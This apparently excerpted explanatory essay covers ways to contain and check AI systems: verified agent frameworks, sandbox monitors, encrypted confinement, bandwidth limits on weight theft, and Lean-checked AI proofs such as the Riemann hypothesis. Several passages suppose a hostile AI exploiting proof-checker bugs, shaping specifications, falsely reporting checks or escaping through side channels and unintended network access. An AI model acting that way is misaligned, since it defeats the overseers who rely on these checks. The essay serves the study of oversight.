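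## A container proved to hold whatever the model emits

The sealed room that Cohen and colleagues designed removes an AI's reasons for seeking power only if the AI learns in the way their theorem assumes. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead assume nothing about the model in an AI agent and prove a property of the software around it. An agent is a language model that acts through a program called an agentic framework. The model only produces text. The framework works out which action the text calls for and carries it out, for example by opening a file or running a tool. Because the framework is a conventional program, people can prove that it never carries out a forbidden action, and the proof applies to any model they connect to it.

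### Every action a model could request

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language in which programmers state what their code must do and an automatic checker tries to prove that it does. The model appears in the proof as a procedure with no code inside, declared only to return a value of a type called Action, so Dafny has to allow for every value of that type. Specialists call such a procedure a "havoc oracle", where "oracle" means a source of unknown values, not a system that answers questions.

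The type covers the kinds of action that the framework accepts and details such as which file to read. Suppose an agent may read files only in a folder called /work. If the model emits a request for /work/notes, the framework reads the file and records the path. If the model emits a request for /home/keys, the framework rejects it and leaves the record unchanged. Dafny treats the path as an unknown instead of trying paths one by one, and it considers the case where the path is inside the folder and the case where it is not. In both cases, if every recorded path was inside the folder before the step, the same is true afterwards. The record starts empty, so the property holds after any number of steps, whatever the model emits.

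Moon and Varshney state this in general form. At each step the framework is in a state s, receives an action a, produces an event e in the outside world and moves to a state s′. A rejected action counts as an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true for exactly those steps that people are willing to allow. According to the theorem, for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, each step satisfies

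Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The proof has two stages. Dafny first checks that a simple model of the framework, containing little besides the policy, never breaks that policy, using the kind of argument just given for /work. It then checks that a detailed model of the framework matches the simple one. The two must start in matching states, and every step of the detailed model must correspond to a step of the simple one with the same action and a matching event. If the simple step obeys the policy, the detailed step must too. Any run of the detailed model therefore has a counterpart in the simple one, action by action, so the detailed model never breaks the policy either. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python so that people can run it with a real AI model.

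The theorem makes no assumptions about the model's training, aims or intelligence. A cleverer model may choose better among the available actions, but it gains no new ones, so the guarantee does not weaken as models improve.

### Verifying a small framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, using an interface with four kinds of action. They used Dafny to prove that the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and never exceeds a set number of steps. They also ran the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They believe they were the first to formally verify an agentic framework in this way, although *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) had made a similar claim three months earlier for a framework written in Lean.

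Two Claude models did most of the writing. They read the code, wrote the specification and the proofs, and revised proofs that Dafny rejected. The researchers did four runs on two example agents, one that reads files and one that answers questions from documents it retrieves. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (words or parts of words). Dafny then checked each path through an agent's program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Nobody has to trust the Claude models' proofs, because Dafny checks them.

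People do have to trust the specification, and the second agent shows how that can go wrong. This agent was allowed to read only documents on an approved list, but the researchers' template for the specification had a record of tool calls and no record of documents. When the AI wrote the safety property without seeing the agent's code, it used the record of tool calls to stand for documents, so the proof did cover them. When it could see the code, it recognised that reading a document was not a tool call and left the record empty. Dafny then proved that every recorded tool call was on the approved list, which is true of an empty record but does not prevent the agent from reading unapproved documents.

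The faulty specification also passed three tests that Moon and Varshney had built to catch faulty specifications. One test checks that Dafny can parse the specification, and the other two deliberately damage the proof and require Dafny to reject it. Moon and Varshney reported the failure themselves and recommended also testing that each record in the policy can contain something.

A specification gap can also be more ordinary. The published theorem requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the check compares only the text, it would accept /work/../home/keys, which starts with /work but leads to /home/keys, because ".." means the folder above. Programmers know this trick and can guard against it, but Dafny would not warn them if they forgot.

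The guarantee also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that the agent can affect the world only through the verified framework. A bug in the operating system or an open network connection would break this condition, and the proof could not reveal it. Anthropic reported a lapse of this general kind in September 2026. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet when Anthropic believed they were closed. A proof about a framework running in such an environment would still be correct, but the agent could affect the world without going through the framework. Somebody therefore also has to inspect the machines and their network settings. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a conventional sandbox, which restricts what the whole process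 can reach.

### Permitted actions with harmful contents

Suppose engineers add an action that sends a file to a laboratory, and the policy allows only one address. People ask the confined system for the bacon microbe, and it sends the genome to that address. The engineers can use Dafny to prove that no file ever goes anywhere else. But the action, the address and the event are the same whether the microbe is harmless or poisons the river, so the proof doesn't help the laboratory decide whether to grow it.

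Moon and Varshney accept this limit and leave truthfulness, deception and manipulation to other methods. They argue that the most serious failures of agents, such as copying model weights to an outsider or making irreversible payments, all require an action at the boundary. That fairly describes an agent that acts for itself, but when people carry out a system's plans, the system can do harm without requesting a forbidden action.

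The framework can inspect a file's contents if people have an exact test for them. A policy could let a system release only two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-896, and the framework would multiply them to check. Nobody has an equally exact test for harmless microbes, so the laboratory could require a biologist's approval instead. *Agenra* (2026) describes a verified monitor for such approvals. The monitor checks that an approval exists and that the agent uses it up, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly.

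The guarantee is also weaker when the agent's permitted actions are broader. A proof that the agent takes only permitted actions rules out very little if one of them is "run any command". *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that need this freedom. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command uses, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and tries to upload it again. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the commands are identical, because the report now contains confidential data.

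In tests on coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. Its scope excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues call these "purely semantic" and argue that no formal guardrail can prevent them without making the agent less useful. An example would be a harmful genome in a file that the agent is allowed to send.

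### Why harm is undecidable and the boundary is not

A 2016 theorem seems to rule out any guarantee of this kind. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can do this for every program.

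Suppose a procedure called Harm could always determine whether a program does harm. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so we could use Harm to determine whether T finishes. No procedure can do that for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

The theorem concerns a perfect filter, because Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if people can block it whenever it would do harm and allow it otherwise. In terms of the earlier model of checking, they ruled out a checker that, for every possible program, catches the harmful ones (d = 1) and never rejects the harmless ones (f = 0). The theorem does not rule out a checker that rejects everything it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker never accepts a harmful program, but it will also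 reject some harmless ones, perhaps a great many.

The theorem also does not apply to Moon and Varshney's proof, which doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do. Suppose the program built from T runs as the model inside their framework. If T finishes, the program requests the harmful action, and the framework rejects the request because the policy forbids that action. If T never finishes, the program never makes the request. The framework prevents the harmful action in both cases, so nobody needs to know whether T finishes.

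Moon and Varshney restrict only the framework, and the AI inside can be as general as its developers like. This answers an objection from Alfonseca and colleagues, who knew that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought this would not help with a superintelligence. They expected people to want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which require general programs that take in the state of the world. The objection has more force when people use the output. If the AI's answer to an epidemic is a piece of software, no procedure can sort every such program correctly into harmful and harmless. People could demand a proof with the software and reject any that lacks one, but they would first have to specify exactly what counts as harmless.

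### Running the AI under encryption

Lampson's confined programs could leak information through the load they put on a machine, and Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover timing or similar side effects. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes closing such channels with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In a toy version, the data's owner hides the number 5 by adding a secret 31, and hides 8 by adding a secret 46. The computer adds the results, 36 and 54, and returns 90. The owner subtracts 31 and 46 to get 13, which is 5 + 8. Real schemes are far more secure and can multiply as well as add, and those two operations together are enough to run any program.

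In Christiano's proposal, the operator encrypts the AI and runs it encrypted, well away from the secret key. The operator then destroys the AI and tests its output, which is still encrypted. Decrypting a single bit shows whether the output passed, and the operator decrypts the rest only if it did. If the encryption is sound, nobody can distinguish a computer running the encrypted AI from one running a harmless program, so the AI cannot be signalling through heat, radio waves or timing.

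How much harm can still get out depends on the test. Christiano pointed out that an AI can influence people by choosing among several acceptable solutions, but not when a problem has only one correct answer, such as factoring RSA-896. An AI asked for a microbe has a lot of choice, since many genomes might pass whatever test people could write.

Encryption also slows computing enormously. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) needed just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor for each token produced by Llama-3-8B, a small language model, so a 500-token answer would take about 14 hours. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 130-token prompt for the same model in 94.5 seconds on one processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. Both teams encrypted the user's text to keep it private but left the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unencrypted. Christiano's operator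 would have to encrypt the weights too, which would slow the computation further, and the leading models are much larger than Llama-3-8B.

*FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a post on LessWrong, estimates that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of a thousand to a million, and concludes that encrypted confinement is unlikely to arrive in time to matter. Much of its argument concerns encrypting a model's whole development, including training, but someone who wanted a single valuable proof from a finished model might wait weeks for it. The post also warns that whoever held the key to a very powerful system would control whether and when to release it.

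*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes dividing the computation among three parties instead. For each secret number, each party receives a different point on a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. A single point reveals nothing about the number, but any two determine it, so the secrecy fails if two parties pool their points. The parties can add and multiply hidden numbers by calculating with their own points and exchanging a few more. In a demonstration on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, the method ran about three times slower than the unprotected program. That is a far smaller slowdown than homomorphic encryption causes, but the demonstration was tiny compared with a language model.

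### Limiting how much data leaves

AI companies already use a much simpler restriction. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. But the weights are so large that copying them out takes a lot of bandwidth, and security systems can detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems.

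This protection depends entirely on size. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. The recommendation "Release strain 12; the tests found nothing harmful." has 51 characters, which is 408 bits at eight bits per character, or about one twenty-billionth as much. The times below assume a limit of a million bits per second, chosen for illustration:

| What leaves | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
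| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | about 93 days |
| A bacterial genome of 5 million letters | 10 million bits | 10 seconds |
| The recommendation to release strain 12 | 408 bits | less than a thousandth of a second |

Three months may well be long enough for someone to notice a theft, but nobody could intercept the genome or the recommendation by watching for unusual traffic, because ordinary answers are about the same size. Even under a much stricter rate limit, people would still have to vet the possible answers, as with low-bandwidth oracles. At one bit every three seconds, the genome would take almost a year to send, but the recommendation would take about 20 minutes.

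## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that computers accept and nobody has read

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, even one many gigabytes long, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. This makes mathematics a natural subject for an oracle. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) described computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive oracles for a single subject. These systems give answers without proofs, and some of the answers are wrong. For example, simplifying √(x²) to x is right when x is 3 but wrong when x is −3. Sarma and Hay warned that a more general AI could exploit such flaws to give users answers that were hard to verify. They wanted researchers to connect computer algebra systems to theorem provers, which check every step of a proof.

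In 2017 this was slow, because writing a proof for a theorem prover was often harder than doing the mathematics by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved that theorem, so the AI had a human argument to work from, but it had none for the Riemann hypothesis.

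### A theorem released as code

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a version that is easier to picture. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x (the natural logarithm of x) is prime. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n never differs from the total this rule predicts by much more than √n. Up to a trillion, the rule predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only about 38,000.

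On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a four-page note and an archive of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The archive proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. It contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of the note. Alpöge says in the note that he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

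Alpöge released no readable paper. He wrote in his note that the prose version was more than 250,000 pages long and unfit to post. Three days later he called that figure a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real length is 60,000 pages, which would take a mathematician reading 20 pages a day more than eight years. For three days people had believed a false page count on his word, but they could check the theorem itself with the code.

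The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared "full confidence" in it. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. People review it, and it holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof leaves nothing to the reader's judgment. Suppose Lean already has proofs that every number divisible by 4 is divisible by 2 and that 12 is divisible by 4. To prove that 12 is divisible by 2, an author instructs Lean to apply the general theorem to 12 and to the fact about 12. Lean puts 12 into the theorem and gets "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is divisible by 2". It then checks that the supplied fact matches the "if" part exactly and that the conclusion matches the statement to be proved. If the author had supplied a proof that 12 is divisible by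 3, Lean would have rejected the step. The check doesn't depend on why anyone would want to prove the result, and it works the same way for a proof of a million steps.

The kernel is the part of Lean that makes these comparisons. Most of Lean consists of other programs, which help authors find proofs and translate short instructions into the long chains of steps that the kernel reads. Those programs and the author can make mistakes, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so people need to be sure only of the kernel. Developers keep it small because a small program is easier to inspect and to rewrite from scratch. Programmers have written many alternatives, and a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena, now lists 36 checkers.

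Like Moon and Varshney's container, the kernel works without assumptions about the system that wrote the proof. But a container only guarantees limits on a system's actions, while the kernel checks the content of the output, so people can rely on that content.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post lists four questions that people should answer before they accept Lean code written by an AI as a reason to believe a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as the criteria for their certificate.

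A proof checker cannot tell whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, because it compares a proof only with the statement it is given. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a mistaken Lean version that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Nobody could have proved it, but a mistake can also turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and then a valid proof would show very little.

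The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line in Mathlib. In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are well-understood exceptions, and the function has no proper value at 1. The line depends on Mathlib's definition of zeta, which specialists in number theory and in Lean had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that work, including the formal statement, 16 months before anyone had a proof. People had therefore written the specification, and the producer had no chance to shape it.

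Other theorems lack this advantage. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's code proved it, since most wrong definitions would make the theorem false. This reasoning is reasonable for honest mistakes, but much weaker if the producer might prefer to prove an easier theorem.

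*Does the code compile?* Lean has to turn the source text into a complete proof, which for large projects takes an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran them in a sandbox in case they deleted his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the code on it.

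This was generous, but the checker still depended on the producer for the means of checking. More people could compile the Riemann proof themselves. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors at MIT on the day of release. Within a day, dozens of people had reported the same result, and their computers had all produced an identical file containing the complete proof.

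*Does the code prove that statement?* An author can give a familiar name to an unfamiliar definition, so a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could be about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that builds only on Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's archive, and they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the archive's 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte.

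An author could also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If that axiom asserted the Riemann hypothesis, Lean would accept the hypothesis without the rest of the archive. Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics uses routinely.

Running the same kernel again cannot rule out that the proof exploits a bug in it, so people ran other kernels. They worked from the exported proof, a file that cannot execute commands on the machine that reads it. The checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean's own kernel and the checker lean4lean also accepted every compiled file in turn, although lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and passed them only after Sutherland raised the limit. Some older versions of the checkers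 could not read the proof, but none rejected it.

The communities listed the official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported file, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, found that the kernel was still checking the file the following morning. This discrepancy soon stopped mattering, because on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a new proof of exactly the same statements, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels, including two versions of Lean's own kernel, accepted the new proof after a five-hour run.

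Reading the original at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take a person about 24 years. The con-leche check takes minutes on a large server with about 50 gigabytes of memory, so a university department can easily repeat it. Ordinary refereeing compares poorly with this check. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had found problems in it.

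### A false proof that passed two checkers

A single error in a kernel can make it worthless. A contradiction implies every statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of a contradiction can be made to accept the Riemann hypothesis, its negation and any other statement.

Lean's kernel had such an error until July 2026, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, people who start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, will eventually reach 1. Starting from 3, for example, they get 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers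 had a fix ready within an hour.

An outdated version of nanoda had also accepted the false proof. The programmer Chris Bailey had written nanoda separately, in another programming language, so that it would not repeat the official kernel's mistakes. It did not share the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The false proof got past both programs only because it used both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

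De Moura concluded that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date. That seems right for proofs with honest mistakes. If each of two unrelated checkers accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, both will accept only about one in a million. But as the July proof shows, these rates can't simply be multiplied when a producer looks for weaknesses, because the producer needs to find only one faulty proof that both checkers accept. Adding checkers also helps less when they share code or design. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author copied that part of the kernel's design.

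Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Aaronson thought that a sufficiently motivated AI almost certainly could exploit one until developers fix the remaining problems, but he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof and bet that the proof would stand. He pointed out that nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. This is good evidence about AI systems as companies use them now, but weaker evidence about a system that people have confined because they suspect it wants to deceive them.

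Once users of such a system have exported a proof, its producer can no longer change it, but they can still test it with checkers written later. This gives them an advantage, because even a producer that had studied every published kernel couldn't know what the next one would catch. For much the same reason, Armstrong wanted people to choose which of an oracle's answers to test only after the oracle had answered.

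### A checker with its own proof

After the July bug, Lean's developers added new tests, and an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel. Nanoda caught all of these. But searching for bugs cannot show that none remain, so Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it would never accept a false theorem.

On 30 July Breitner explained a first design to Claude, a modified copy of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system based on set theory. After a few weeks of revisions the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical and he abandoned it. One tool that came out of the work was useful on its own, and by November he had created con-leche. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, have been formally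 proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. This guarantee also covers flaws in Lean's logic itself, which running more kernels for the same logic would not reveal.

So Claude worked on both con-leche's forerunner and the Riemann proof. With an ordinary checker, that would be a concern even if Claude had written only a little of the code. A model might bring the same misunderstanding to a proof and to the program that checks it, and a hostile model would need only one faulty line to get its invalid proofs accepted. How much Claude wrote matters much less with con-leche, because the proof of correctness applies to the code regardless of who wrote it. Even if Claude had written all of it, people would mainly have to check that the correctness theorem covers what they need and that its proof is valid.

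Some circularity remains. Con-leche is itself a Lean project, so a bug in Lean could in principle make a faulty proof of its correctness look valid. For the Riemann proof to be false, though, it would also have to deceive nanoda, which owes nothing to con-leche. The table shows why the combination is more convincing than any one of them:

| Checker | Relation to the others | The false proof of July 2026 | The original Riemann proof |
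|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The standard for the rest | Accepted, until the fix | Accepted, file by file |
| nanoda | Separately written | Accepted by an outdated version only | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Partly copied from the official kernel | Had the same bug | Accepted, file by file |
| con-leche | New, with a proof of its correctness | Did not exist yet | Accepted |

Claude also helped run the checks, since Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A dishonest tool could falsely report that a check had succeeded. To address this, both published their logs, and Sutherland also posted the exported proof with a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration. Anyone who distrusts them can download the proof and run a checker without Claude.

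### Using a theorem that nobody understands

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use those results without the assumption. They have already begun to do so in Lean. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a simple claim about divisors: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, slightly over the limit of about 19,237. Volunteers didn't need to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true to apply it to Robin's claim. By 22 November they had combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof of the equivalence, and a computer had checked the resulting proof that no larger number breaks the limit.

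Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized hypothesis, which covers Dirichlet L-functions, is true. About 190,000 rounds of the test can now prove whether a number as long as the factors of RSA-896 is prime. The practical gain is small because other methods could already certify primes of that size. Aaronson makes a similar point about number theory as a whole. He thinks a weaker form of the hypothesis, which AI proved in October, already had most of the consequences of the full one.

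People who use the theorem have to pay attention to its exact wording. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which Alpöge's theorem does not cover. In 1967 Christopher Hooley deduced from one of these wider versions that there are infinitely many primes p, such as 7, whose reciprocals repeat only after p − 1 digits (1/7 = 0.142857142857…). Someone who read that AI had proved the generalized hypothesis could wrongly take Hooley's result as settled, and no kernel could catch that mistake.

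Alpöge expects his method to extend to more of these functions. Other mathematicians can't easily judge whether he is right, because that depends on how the proof works. Maier wrote on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof like this lacks what mathematicians want from one. Proofs have traditionally contained ideas that experts can grasp, discuss and build on, and have let readers check a result themselves instead of accepting someone's testimony.

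Benjamin Friedman raised the matter of testimony a week before Alpöge's release, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers believing them basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He sees Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic that every mathematician must answer to. But he thinks mathematicians also use scepticism to test and improve their own mental pictures, and a certificate does not help them do that.

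Hales cares that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilization to depend on it. He has reason to doubt that human readers provide this, because referees spent years on his original proof of the Kepler conjecture and could say only that they were 99% certain of it. De Toffoli and Duede themselves accept that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians have to trust one another outside their own fields. Friedman's word "authority" covers both trusting a referee and trusting the certificate, which are rather different. Nobody can repeat a referee's reading, but anyone who doubts the certificate can run con-leche or write another checker. That person still has to trust software, though not Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic.

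Calling the theorem "empty" therefore seems too strong, because people can use it with more confidence than most of what they read in journals. The word more accurately describes what mathematicians had learned about prime numbers by the end of November. The Lean and Mathlib communities claimed only that the statement and proof are correct, and said they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can reconstruct those ideas, which he thinks will probably take years.

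That work started at once. Sernau's version is about 230 times shorter than the original, which supports Alpöge's hunch that most of his proof was unnecessary. But shorter code isn't always easier to follow. The edition that Sernau's team calls readable is 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact one. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each to the code. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, from Plus Maths, describes a talk on the proof on 1 December, for which hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre.

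Rubinstein has come closest to a written account, with a 265-page draft in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. He wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and no kernel has checked the text. Torres describes research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. An explanation of the Riemann proof could likewise be wrong even though the theorem is right, so mathematicians will have to read and referee it themselves.

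Until they do, everyone who uses the theorem is relying only on the fact that the checkers accepted its proof. A confined system could have released only that verdict, which takes one bit, instead of a compressed file of about 62 billion bits. But then Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others could not have run their own checks, and nobody could have started to find out why the theorem is true.

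## OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers: what was proved and who will check

The Riemann proof concerned a single famous theorem, and dozens of volunteers checked it within a day. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, all produced by an AI model it had not released. They offer full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so OpenAI reported progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

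Under half of the manuscripts came with Lean code, though the counts vary. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 300 formalized main results from 719 manuscripts. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) put the number of machine-verified papers at 162. OpenAI warned that results without Lean code might contain errors.

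OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and spell out assumptions, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A spokesperson described this as the normal, iterative life of a research manuscript.

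Three of the roughly 420 papers without Lean code have been withdrawn, which is less than 1%. The share with errors serious enough for withdrawal may be higher, because nobody knows how many of the others have been read closely. The sign error also shows that mistakes in this collection can spread from paper to paper, so reviewers would do well to start with the papers that others depend on.

By mid-November there was little sign of an organised effort to review the rest. Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog on 12 November that nobody had systematically applied his four tests for AI-written Lean code to the release, although he had no reason to expect any failures. DeMillo and Lipton mention reports that expert referees are now screening selected manuscripts. They object that referees breach the norms of peer review if they know where a paper comes from and what result the sponsor expects. The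 most visible organised response came on 7 October, when an association of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. The Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted its statement. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) mentions several such "alliances" for human mathematics.

### What the Lean files prove

Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement, which may not match the intended theorem (a specification gap). Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. It still compiles, since Lean lets an author define a statement without proving it, but no proof of it could pass the kernel.

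A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose an author writes "for some" where Fermat's theorem needs "for all". The statement now requires only that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for some whole numbers a, b and c and some exponent n of at least 3. Setting a, b and c to 1 and n to 3 proves it, because 1 + 1 is not 1. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the author could still name the result "FermatsLastTheorem".

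Buzzard found nothing so crude in OpenAI's release, but for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, without any restriction. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. He adds that OpenAI never said otherwise, and his impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who took the presence of Lean code as proof of the main theorem would be wrong in about one case in eight.

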